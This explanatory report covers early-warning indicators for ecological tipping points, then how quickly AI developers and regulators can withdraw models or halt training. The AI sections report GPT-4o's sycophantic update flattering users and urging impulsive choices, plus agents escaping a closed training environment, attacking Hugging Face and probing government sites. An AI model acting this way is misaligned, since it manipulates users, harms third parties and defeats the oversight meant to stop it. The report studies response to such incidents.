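The product kT is the length of the record measured in recovery times. The record must span 50 recovery times to reduce the error to 20 per cent. That takes about a year for algae that recover in a week, but 250 years for a fish stock that recovers in five years. Counting the fish daily would hardly help, because each count would add almost no information to the previous day's.

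The relative error also grows as the system approaches the threshold. If k falls to a quarter of its healthy value, the same window contains a quarter as many recovery times, and the relative error doubles.

### Noise and the alarm limit

Counting errors make a trend harder to see. Suppose the variance of a fish population doubles from 1 to 2, while survey errors add a constant 3. The variance in the data then rises from 4 to 5, an increase of only 25 per cent, and 20 yearly counts are too few to distinguish that from chance.

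A manager who wants few false alarms has to set a high limit, which delays the true alarm. For example, an indicator might fluctuate around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 while a lake is healthy. Twenty years before the lake crosses its threshold, the indicator's average begins to rise by 0.2 a year. Each year's value is independent, and the alarm sounds the first time the indicator exceeds the limit.

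| Alarm limit | Average wait for a false alarm in a healthy lake | Typical (median) true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 years | 17 years before the threshold |
| 2 | 44 years | 14 years before |
| 3 | 740 years | 9 years before |
| 4 | about 32,000 years | 4 years before |

A limit of 2 looks reasonable for a single lake, but an agency that watches 100 healthy lakes would get more than two false alarms a year. It might well raise the limit to 3, which would cut false alarms to about one every seven years but shorten the warning by about five years for every lake that is in trouble. The right limit depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which is why Contamin and Ellison counted a late alarm as five times as bad as a premature one. Real indicators are harder to tune than this one, because overlapping windows make neighbouring values similar.

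### Slow ecosystems and fast drivers

van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021), in *No warning for slow transitions*, measured how much the speed of a system matters. They used four simple models with two or more stable states: an overharvested resource, a lake receiving nutrients, a population that dies out when it becomes too sparse, and tropical tree cover. Each had the form

dX = ε(f(X, c)dt + σdW)

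where c is the driver and ε sets how quickly the system responds. They varied ε from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran each setting 100 times, while the driver rose slowly past the threshold. From each run they kept the last 2,500 observations before the shift and calculated autocorrelation and standard deviation in a window half that long. A trend counted as significant if it was stronger than 97.5 per cent of the trends in artificial records that had the same overall variability but no approaching threshold.

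In all four models, slower systems gave weaker trends and more runs with no significant trend. The error formula suggests this is because slower systems recover fewer times in 2,500 observations. A system that responds a tenth as fast recovers a tenth as many times, so the relative error in its estimated recovery rate is about three times as large.

van der Bolt and colleagues then kept the harvesting model's response speed fixed and raised the driver at different rates. Faster drivers gave weaker trends. This was partly because fewer observations fitted in before the shift: at 0.0024 units per step, the driver's whole rise took 500 steps, compared with 2,000 at a quarter of that speed. But the trends were still weaker when they compared records of equal length. Strong shocks caused a further problem by tipping the system earlier, while it was still fairly resilient and there was less slowing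 to detect.

The ecosystems that need the longest notice can also be the hardest to assess. Corals and trees live for decades, and van der Bolt et al. cite fragmented English forests that had not settled into their new state after 1,000 years. Slowness also helps, because managers may still have time to reverse the driver after it crosses the threshold, as in the model fishery. But people would have to notice the danger and agree to act, which is difficult when the evidence is weak and each generation gets used to the condition it grew up with.

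### How indicators did on lake records

In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems* (2016), Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues tested four indicators on five lakes with well-understood histories. They chose 14 measurements, such as water clarity or the biomass of one plankton group, and obtained 16 records that each led up to an abrupt change.

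| Indicator | Records with the expected trend (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | 10 |
| Strength of slow swings relative to rapid ones | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 9 |
| Skewness | 7 |

The indicators succeeded in 36 of 64 attempts, while coin tosses would succeed in about 32. At least one of the four indicators worked in 14 of the 16 records, which is no better than chance, because four independent coin tosses produce at least one head 15 times in 16. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose together in only five records. Only 3 of the 64 trends could be distinguished from chance in more than half of the comparisons with artificial data. All four indicators failed for the cloudiness not caused by algae in Lake Veluwe, one of the five lakes.

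Gsell and colleagues also measured lead time by removing the final year of each record, then the final two years, and so on, until the trend disappeared. In 14 records, at least one indicator would have given a signal one to more than ten years ahead. But in 17 cases the trend was already present in the shortest record they tested, which was three years long. A manager would have had an alarm from almost the start of monitoring, with no way to tell when the danger became pressing. The test also included no lakes that stayed healthy, so it could not show how often healthy lakes would give the same signal.

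*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, by O'Brien and colleagues, covers plankton in nine lakes. It includes 44 records that led to a critical transition, meaning a shift across a fold bifurcation, and 242 that did not. Several lakes changed abruptly without meeting the criteria for a critical transition, and critical slowing down may give no warning of such changes.

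The best method combined records of several kinds of plankton and recalculated the indicator each time new data arrived. On yearly data, its probability of classifying a record correctly was 0.71, but the 95 per cent interval was 0.47 to 0.87, so it may be no better than guessing. Ordinary rolling windows applied to one record at a time scored 0.29. These figures overstate accuracy, because O'Brien's group first looked for the ways of removing trends and seasons that gave the most correct predictions in the lakes that shifted.

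### The limits of detection

Indicators might perform poorly in the field because the data are messy. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) tested how well they can do under favourable conditions, using simulated data that obeyed the indicators' assumptions exactly. They fitted two models to each of three records, one in which the system is stable and one in which it drifts steadily towards a fold. They then simulated 500 new records from each model and counted how often a method could tell the two sets apart.

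The table compares rising variance with a likelihood test, which measures how much more probable the data are under the drifting model than under the stable one. It gives the share of approaching collapses that each method caught, with false alarms allowed in 5 per cent of stable systems.

| Record behind the simulations | Observations | Rising variance | Likelihood test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population in an increasingly toxic environment | 40 | 25% | 61% |
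| Water fleas in a laboratory tank | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Past climate from Antarctic ice | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

A method that catches 5 per cent of collapses and raises false alarms in 5 per cent of stable systems gives no information. Stable systems often showed strong upward trends by chance, because a rolling window turns a few unusual years into a long, smooth rise. The likelihood test did much better with the same data, so part of the problem is the choice of statistic. But with only 16 observations, the test still missed two-thirds of collapses.

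### Machine-learning detectors

In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021) relied on the mathematical fact that very different systems come to obey one of a few standard equations close to a threshold. A neural network trained on simulated systems might therefore recognise an approaching threshold in a real one. They generated random two-variable equations, found those with thresholds, and simulated each system as its driver moved towards the threshold. The network learned to sort the simulated records into three types of threshold and a fourth class with no threshold ahead.

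Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 84 per cent with 500 observations and 88 per cent with 1,500 on simulated records it had not seen. It clearly beat variance and autocorrelation in six of eight comparisons on data from other models, ancient climate, Mediterranean sediments and a heated tube that begins to hum. Few ecosystems have such long records, because 500 monthly samples take almost 42 years to collect.

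Much can go wrong when a related network, EWSNet, is used on real lakes. Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues (2022) reported in *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* that it reliably predicted real transitions, including collapses of ecological populations. O'Brien's group, which included some of EWSNet's developers, then tested two versions of it on the plankton records, one of which was trained on data rescaled to a common range.

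| Version and data | Correct when a transition was coming | Correct when none was coming |
|---|---|---|
| Unscaled, monthly | 92% | 20% |
| Unscaled, yearly | 88% | 6% |
| Scaled, monthly | 12% | 77% |
| Scaled, yearly | 8% | 97% |

The unscaled version almost always raised an alarm. With yearly data, it did so for 88 per cent of the records that were followed by a transition and 94 per cent of those that were not, so an alarm was, if anything, weak evidence against a transition. The network's developers advise retraining it for each lake, but O'Brien's group did not do this because suitable training data were hard to produce.

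More recent detectors still depend on how much of the record they receive. Grohganz, Bury and colleagues (2026), in *An Earth system deep learning classifier for tipping point detection*, trained a network to recognise only folds. For the carbon record before a sudden warming about 56 million years ago, the version for long records gave a probability of 0.99 that a fold was coming, while the version that used only the last 500 observations gave a probability of 0.87 that none was. A further check rejected the long-record result. The network had misclassified 76 per cent of one gentler, reversible kind of transition as folds, and the check reduced such errors to about 32 per cent. The probabilities reported for past events come from the last step before each transition, so they show whether the network recognised the event but not how early.

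### Do any studies measure lead time?

A few newer studies measure how far ahead a prediction works. Zhuge, Li and Chen (2025), in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, trained a network to estimate the driver level at which a system will tip. On simulated records, its average error was about 9 per cent of the remaining distance to that level. They also plotted the error against that distance, which is close to plotting it against lead time.

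One test of the network used real data from an experiment in which researchers exposed cyanobacteria to stronger light each day until the population collapsed at a light level of 1,091. The light rose by 23 units a day, and some of the records given to the network ended at 879, about nine days before the collapse. All the predictions fell between 1,074 and 1,106, within a day of the actual collapse. In a climate model where the Atlantic circulation collapsed in year 1758, the predictions ranged from year 1717 to year 1771. A manager who relied on the latest of these would have expected the collapse 13 years after it happened.

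*Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026) reports prediction error against lead time for four model systems, and gives the longest lead time at which predictions remain fairly accurate. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025), which studies the Atlantic circulation, aims to give a running probability of collapse because an earlier network could make predictions only at fixed lead times. These lead times are measured up to the shift itself, so they overstate the time a manager would have to act.

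Analysts can also use an ordinary indicator to estimate when a system will reach its threshold. Near a fold, if the driver rises steadily, the square of the recovery rate, k, falls to zero in a straight line that they can extend. Suppose k was 0.8 twenty years ago and is 0.6 now. Its square has dropped from 0.64 to 0.36 and would reach zero in about 26 years. If the latest estimate of k could be 20 per cent too high or too low, the time remaining could be anywhere from 11 to 85 years. The method also fails if the driver changes pace or the system is still too far from the threshold for the straight-line relationship to hold. Du Plessis and colleagues therefore argue that a forecast should cover a stated period, such as the next 20 years, since otherwise nobody can show that it was wrong.

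### Keeping a distance, and cutting faster

Managers do not need a warning if they never let the driver come near the threshold. How far away they should stay depends on how well they know where the threshold is. Suppose scientists estimate it at 100, with a standard deviation of 15. Holding the driver at 90 leaves a 25 per cent chance that it has already crossed the threshold. At 80 the chance is 9 per cent, and at 70 it is 2 per cent. Each ten-unit reduction gives up the same amount of output but lowers the risk by less than the one before. If the system is also subject to random shocks, the margin should be wider.

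Managers can also make late warnings more useful by preparing to cut the driver faster. This moves back the last date when action can still work, even if the warning statistics don't improve. For a lake, this could mean issuing discharge permits that expire every year, or building spare treatment capacity before anyone needs it. Around Lake Mendota, it would mean controlling erosion as well as fertiliser.

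Managers who can act quickly can also set a higher alarm limit, which means fewer false alarms. With the invented indicator above, those who need only four years' notice can set the limit at 4 and will almost never get a false alarm, while those who need 14 years have to set it at 2 and accept one every few decades.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

A preset stopping rule, like the one at Peter Lake, saves time on the decision but not necessarily on confirming the alarm. Confirmation was the slow part for Western Baltic cod, so a rule that took effect only after confirmation would have saved very little time. Du Plessis and colleagues suggest that scientists could sometimes issue a short warning at once and the full assessment later.

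There is also evidence that people cooperate less when they are unsure where a threshold lies. A negotiated limit might help. Fishing nations can agree to stop fishing cod below a set stock size, even if they never agree on the exact size at which the stock collapses.

Such plans have to be adjustable, because funding and political support fluctuate while the ecosystem deteriorates. Some planners draw up several sequences of measures and specify in advance which observations would make them switch from one to another. A warning that is too weak to justify closing a fishery may still justify moving to the next step.

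### When precaution is worth its cost

If an action has no downside, managers should take it, and Du Plessis and colleagues note that an early warning system would then be pointless. The decision is harder when caution means fewer jobs or less food. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2011), in *Optimal management with potential regime shifts*, asked how the threat of a shift changes the size of the fish stock a manager should keep to get the most value from it over time. They considered shifts that wipe out the stock and shifts that only slow its growth, with a risk that is either outside the manager's control or falls as the stock grows.

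The logic is easiest to follow for a manager who is deciding whether to leave one more tonne of fish in the sea. Let G(s) be the yearly growth of a stock s, r the interest rate, λ(s) the yearly chance of a shift, and L the value of the future catches that a shift would destroy. If the price of fish is constant, the best stock satisfies

G′(s) − λ′(s)·L = r + c·λ(s)

The left side is what the extra tonne brings in each year. The tonne adds growth, and if a larger stock is safer, λ′ is negative and the tonne also reduces the expected loss. The right side is what the manager gives up by waiting to catch it, which includes the interest and possibly the tonne itself. The factor c is 1 if a shift wipes out the stock and 0 if the fish survive.

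For an invented stock with G(s) = 0.5s(1 − s/100) and an interest rate of 5 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Risk of a shift | Effect of a shift | Best stock |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45 |
| 2% a year, whatever the manager does | Slower growth | 45 |
| 2% a year, whatever the manager does | Stock wiped out | 43 |
| Falls by 0.1 percentage points per extra unit of stock | Slower growth, costing 100 units of future catch | 55 |
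| Falls as the stock grows | Stock wiped out | Above or below 45 |

Precaution is clearly justified when it reduces the risk and the fish would survive the shift. A manager who cannot influence the risk has no reason to hold back, and if the stock may vanish anyway, it is better to catch slightly more now. The Central Baltic, where inflows were dwindling, was partly in this position. In the last row, caution is better only if the reduction in risk from an extra tonne, multiplied by L, exceeds the risk of losing that tonne.

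This reasoning is based only on the value of the catch, and a town that depends on cod would probably want more caution than the equation implies.

Moderate precaution can sacrifice little catch even if the threshold turns out to be far away. In the example, stocks of 45 and 55 both support a catch of about 12.4 units a year, so a manager who chooses 55 gives up only the ten extra units left in the sea, which is less than one year's catch. Keeping the stock at 80 sacrifices much more, and the fishery gains nothing from it if no threshold is near. The yearly catch falls to 8 units, and the sea holds 35 more units than at a stock of 45. The total loss in present value is about 122 units, or ten years of catch at the lower stock.

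In the equation, the risk recurs every year, even if the stock never changes. This fits a lake that a bad storm could tip at any time. But if the threshold is fixed, any level of the driver that the ecosystem has withstood for long enough must be safe. Only a further increase is then dangerous, which is a reason to stop increasing the driver but not to reduce it.

Suppose a driver is at 80, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from there to 180. Each extra unit of the driver earns 1 a year, worth 20 at 5 per cent interest, and carries a 1 per cent chance of causing a shift. If a shift would cost 3,000, the expected loss from an extra unit is 30 and the manager should stop at 80. If it would cost 1,000, the expected loss is 10 and expansion is worthwhile, at least until the driver reaches 130. By then, there is an even chance that it has crossed the threshold. A manager who stops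 at 80 when the threshold is at 180 gives up gains worth 2,000.

The weak point in this argument is the phrase "long enough". In the model of Lake Mendota, the shift became visible in the water about 45 years after runoff passed the threshold. After twenty years at the same level of runoff with no visible change, the manager would still have had almost no evidence about whether that level was safe.

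## How fast can an AI developer withdraw a model or stop a training run?

A developer can withdraw a hosted model within about a day and stop a training run in minutes if the controls work. Most real cases from 2025 and 2026 took longer because people needed time to notice the problem, believe it and decide what to do. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw them.

### What there is to stop

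An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a large set of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. In a training run, thousands of chips adjust these numbers over weeks or months. The run usually starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens behavior that scores well. Some of these tasks let the model run code or use other tools, so it can do harm before it is released.

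A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the training software saves at intervals so that engineers can resume training after a crash. Checkpoints also limit how much work is lost when a developer stops a run. If the software saves one every three hours, an abrupt stop loses an average of 1.5 hours of training, less than 0.1% of a 90-day run. However, the last checkpoint stays on disk, so the company still has the model as it was at that point.

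Deployment means running copies of the model on servers so that people can use it. A developer may deploy a model to the public or only to its own staff (internal deployment). Either way, the weights stay on machines that the developer controls or rents, and users only send requests and receive answers. If the developer releases the weights instead, anyone can download them and run the model without the developer's help.

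Engineers withdraw a hosted model by refusing requests or redirecting them to another model. This can take more than one switch. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that large models run across many data centres built to avoid single points of failure, and that a company may not control all of them.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early treatment of the problem, lists five kinds of correction: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing some of its abilities, banning some uses, and shutting the model down. The milder ones matter because a company can apply them on weaker evidence than it would want for a shutdown.

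### Reversing the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, attributed this behaviour to relying too much on short-term feedback.

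OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed review. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. This change and several others each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before release, the automated evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later described this as the wrong call.

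The A/B tests may have been misleading, because people often like agreeable answers and the fault itself could have raised the score. The falling autocorrelation in the Baltic plankton records was misleading in the same way.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Days since the rollout began |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Expert testers voice doubts | – |
| Thursday 24 April | Rollout begins | 0 |
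| Friday 25 April | Rollout is complete | 1 |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI recognises the problem and, late that night, changes the system prompt | 3 |
| Monday 28 April | Full rollback begins | 4 |
| Tuesday 29 April | Rollback ends after about 24 hours | 5 |

The system prompt is the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Engineers can change it without retraining the model, so a partial fix took only hours. The full rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The lag was about two days from Sunday, when the company recognised the problem, and more than five days from the testers' doubts.

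This was also an easy withdrawal, because OpenAI had an earlier version ready that did almost the same job. The company has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative. This effectively lowers its alarm limit, so it should expect more false alarms.

### Stopping training runs in 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that acts through tools) reached the public internet during training from an environment that was supposed to be closed. Stan reports that an alert sounded about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful outside query, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

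A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set out a rule for the company's highest-priority alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the September alert was in this category, the stop took five times as long as the rule allows, even though a person knew about the alert after three minutes. Even an instant stop would have come after the agent's first contact with the outside, so it could only have limited what followed.

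Within six days, OpenAI had paused the training, testing and tool use of all its most capable models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company would not resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. Condon (2026) adds in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to pause again as other problems emerge.

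OpenAI will not resume training the model involved. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says that the company plans a new run with better alignment, meaning training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. A checkpoint preserves useful work only if engineers trust its weights. If they don't, stopping sets the developer back far more than an hour and a half.

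OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut it down, then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the first warning signs appeared weeks earlier. If the lag is measured from those signs, OpenAI took weeks to intervene.

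Anthropic, a rival developer, also temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, according to a September report, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In November it delayed pre-training of its next model until at least January 2027, as a precaution rather than in response to an incident, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Delaying a run that hasn't started is the easiest kind of halt, since there is nothing to shut down and no customer loses access.

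### A withdrawal within seven hours

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two new models within about seven hours of receiving a US government order that left it little choice. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported at 12:25 am that the company had disabled both.

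Anthropic disagreed with the order and disputed the evidence behind it, but complied. It therefore spent little or no time confirming a danger or debating whether to act, so the seven hours are a fair estimate of how long implementation alone takes. To be sure of complying, Anthropic went further than the order required and cut off every customer, including Americans. A company that could reliably tell which users the order covered might have kept the models running for the others.

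### What lengthens the lag

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for other products to rely on it. They worry that companies would hesitate more once customers depend on a model, because a shutdown could then break the customers' software or, in some industries, even cause deaths.

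The later cases don't really test this worry. GPT-4o had a close substitute, and Fable 5 reached hundreds of millions of people but was still very new, as the title of the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* indicates. A model that emergency services had used for a year would be much harder to withdraw. O'Brien's group recommend preparing fallback systems and writing the possibility of interruption into contracts. They also suggest keeping a list of critical customers who can keep access when everyone else loses it.

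Commercial pressure adds to the delay. OpenAI says that its new security work was very costly and delayed research, and that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives them another reason to avoid a long halt. Investors may not always punish caution, though. Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading after it announced the delay to pre-training and other limits, but a few hours of trading is weak evidence either way.

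The cost of a halt depends heavily on its length. Suppose a training run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. Half an hour of idle time costs $100,000, so fifty half-hour false alarms cost about as much as one idle day. A two-week pause costs about $67 million, not counting any ground lost to competitors. A developer can therefore afford to let a very sensitive alarm trigger short stops, but will want better evidence before a long one.

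If it is unclear who has the authority to act, a developer can lose the time that a good alarm provides. O'Brien and colleagues recommend one clear owner for the whole process, such as a security team on duty around the clock, with automatic triggers where harm could spread quickly. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) also recommends thresholds that developers set in advance. OpenAI's 30-minute rule sets one and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue, whereas with the GPT-4o update the burden was on the testers who had doubts. The September run shows that companies also need to rehearse stopping.

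AI developers increasingly use their own models. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI halted access to a model in internal use and later redeployed it with restrictions. That rollout was small, but after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had to stop far more internal work, then check each workload before letting it restart. About four weeks later, many workloads involving Astra, an upcoming model, were still paused.

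OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If it then had to shut them all down, it would lose part of its defences. Keeping an older, trusted model in reserve might help, but only if that model can still keep up with the newer ones.

### Weights cannot be recalled

O'Brien and colleagues limited their framework to hosted models because developers have almost no way to enforce restrictions on a model that anyone can download. A commentator quoted by Marketing AI Institute similarly said that OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o only because it had kept the weights private.

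Suppose 10,000 people download a model, the developer then finds it dangerous, and 99 per cent of them agree to delete it. That leaves 100 copies, and any of their owners can upload the model again. The last effective date for published weights is therefore the date of publication, and the developer has to confirm any danger and decide what to do before then. For stolen weights, the last effective date can pass without the developer noticing.

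A leak at one company can also force other companies to act. O'Brien's group imagine a case in which one company's model weights leak, and users of the leaked model develop ways around the filters on a second company's more capable model. Nobody can withdraw the leaked model, so the second company withdraws its own.

Developers can stop publishing weights, but the weights they have already published continue to have effects, just as the phosphorus already in the soils around Lake Mendota would if farmers stopped adding more.

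The comparison between phosphorus in soil and copies of a model fails in several ways. Phosphorus slowly washes out of the soil, and removing 99 per cent of it would protect the lake. Deleting 99 per cent of a model's copies might change nothing, because the remaining ones can easily be copied again. Lake managers can also control erosion. The nearest equivalent for model weights is control over computing power, since firms that rent out chips could refuse to run a dangerous model. This would work less well as chips became cheaper or people made the model smaller.

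Weights are less troublesome than phosphorus in that they do nothing until somebody runs them, whereas phosphorus runs off whenever it rains. Society also has time to prepare, for instance by fixing the software flaws that an old model can find. But a model that was safe to publish may not stay safe. O'Brien and colleagues warn that people keep finding ways to make existing models more capable, such as connecting them to new tools.

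Some harm also remains after a developer withdraws a hosted model. Users keep the answers they have saved, and the changes an agent made on other people's computers persist after its run ends.

### What the companies have promised

The three developers' safety frameworks mostly set conditions for developing a model further or releasing it. They give much less detail about how quickly a company must stop a training run or withdraw a model already in use.

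OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. Under its April 2025 version, the company halts further development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level. The framework gives no deadline in hours or days for halting.

OpenAI faced this situation on 7 August 2026, when it determined that Astra might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. It required its strictest security for all work involving Astra and monitored every use of the model with tools. Work that met the standard continued, but the rest stayed paused, as did the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run. The danger level therefore led to a partial halt, and OpenAI itself decided which work could continue. Under its separate monitoring rules, which are more definite about time, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning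 activity surfacing. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a pause should come within about an hour.

Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2026, Anthropic's promise to delay development and deployment depends on whether it has a lead over its competitors. If it does, it would delay until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it had used up the lead. A two-month lead could therefore mean a delay of about two months, and having no lead could mean no delay. The argument for this condition is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But the condition also makes the promise weakest when competition is closest, which is when companies are most likely to cut corners.

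According to Axios, Anthropic said in August that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Anthropic has adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve later models. Parekh contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation. The wait does not withdraw a model, but it gives staff time to look for problems before the company uses the model in that research.

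The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels. Before publicly releasing a model that reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. For some levels, it also reviews one before large-scale internal use. Like OpenAI's framework, DeepMind's sets no time limit for withdrawing a model that people already use.

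### Estimated lags

The estimates below count time from an alarm or an order, unless the table says otherwise. They exclude the time before anyone notices a problem, which may be days or weeks, and they don't address how much evaluations could shorten it.

| What has to stop | Step | Estimated lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Disabling it after an order | About 7 hours at most | Documented (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) |
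| Hosted model | Restoring the previous version after recognising a fault | About 2 days, including 24 hours for the rollback | Documented (GPT-4o) |
| Hosted model | Withdrawing it when critical services depend on it | Days to weeks | Inferred |
| Training run | Stopping it by hand after the automatic stop fails | About 2.5 hours | Documented (OpenAI, September 2026) |
| Training run | Stopping it with a working automatic stop | Minutes | Inferred |
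| Internal deployment | Cutting off staff and automated research | Hours to days | Inferred |
| Internal deployment | Checking and restarting the paused work | More than 4 weeks for some of it | Documented (OpenAI, July–August 2026) |
| Released weights | Recalling every copy | Not possible | Inferred from how easily people can copy them |

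## How long would a regulator take to halt an AI system?

The European Commission could probably keep a dangerous AI model off the EU market within days or weeks with an emergency power it gained in August 2026. Its ordinary procedure would probably take months, and neither route has a deadline. California and New York make developers report incidents quickly, but their laws on advanced AI do not let any official stop a model. None of these laws clearly allows a regulator to stop a training run.

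### From a first signal to a European order

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and are often built into other companies' products. Its strictest rules are for models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, whose failures could do harm across the EU. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

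The European Commission usually starts by requesting documents, and under *Article 91* of the Act, each request sets its own deadline. If the answers are insufficient, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, the AI Office can test the model itself, but *Article 92* requires it to consult a board of national representatives first. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then request that the developer reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before each of these steps, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which has no time limit.

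Under the Act, the Commission requests a withdrawal, but it can fine a developer that refuses. *Article 101* of the Act caps the fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the developer at least 21 days to answer them.

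| Step | Legal time limit |
|---|---|
| Developer reports a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code |
| Developer answers a request for information | Set in each request |
| AI Office evaluates the model | Access deadline set in each request; no limit on the evaluation |
| Commission requests restriction, withdrawal or recall | None |
| Developer answers preliminary findings before a fine | At least 21 days |
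| Commission imposes a fine | Normally within five years of the conduct |

Suppose a developer reports a cyberattack after 5 days and answers a request for information in 14. Testing takes 30 days and dialogue another 14. The Commission would request a withdrawal on day 63. If the developer refused, the Commission could fine it about 21 days later, on day 84, at the earliest. Only the 5 and the 21 days come from official texts. The other durations are invented, and a complicated evaluation could easily take longer.

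The Commission may be able to demand a model's withdrawal without evaluating it first. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk, but its clause on withdrawal doesn't include that condition. A developer would probably challenge a withdrawal based only on documents.

The fine may also be too small to force a quick withdrawal. Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales. A developer that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU would lose the same amount by withdrawing from that market for 55 days, so it might prefer to pay the fine. It would still have to consider its reputation and the chance of further penalties.

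### The emergency route

The same implementing regulation gives the Commission a faster option. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It has had this power since the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026 (European Commission, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026).

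The Commission needs only a prima facie finding for this, meaning that the evidence points to a breach of the Act on first examination. It does not have to complete an evaluation, and the 21-day period for answering preliminary findings does not apply. An order could therefore follow a clear incident report within days. However, the power depends on a breach, so it might not cover a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule. An EU order would also leave the model running outside the EU.

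The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a July 2026 amendment, extended the AI Office's powers to many AI systems, meaning finished products such as ChatGPT, where the same company or group makes both the product and the model. The office can inspect premises, order a withdrawal or recall, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income on a company that does not comply. It must notify a country's national authority before removing a product from that country's market.

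The amendment sets one deadline for the office. When a national authority suspects a breach and asks the office to act, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. Any investigation would take additional time.

### How soon developers must report

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets deadlines for a first report.

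| Harm involving the model | Report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

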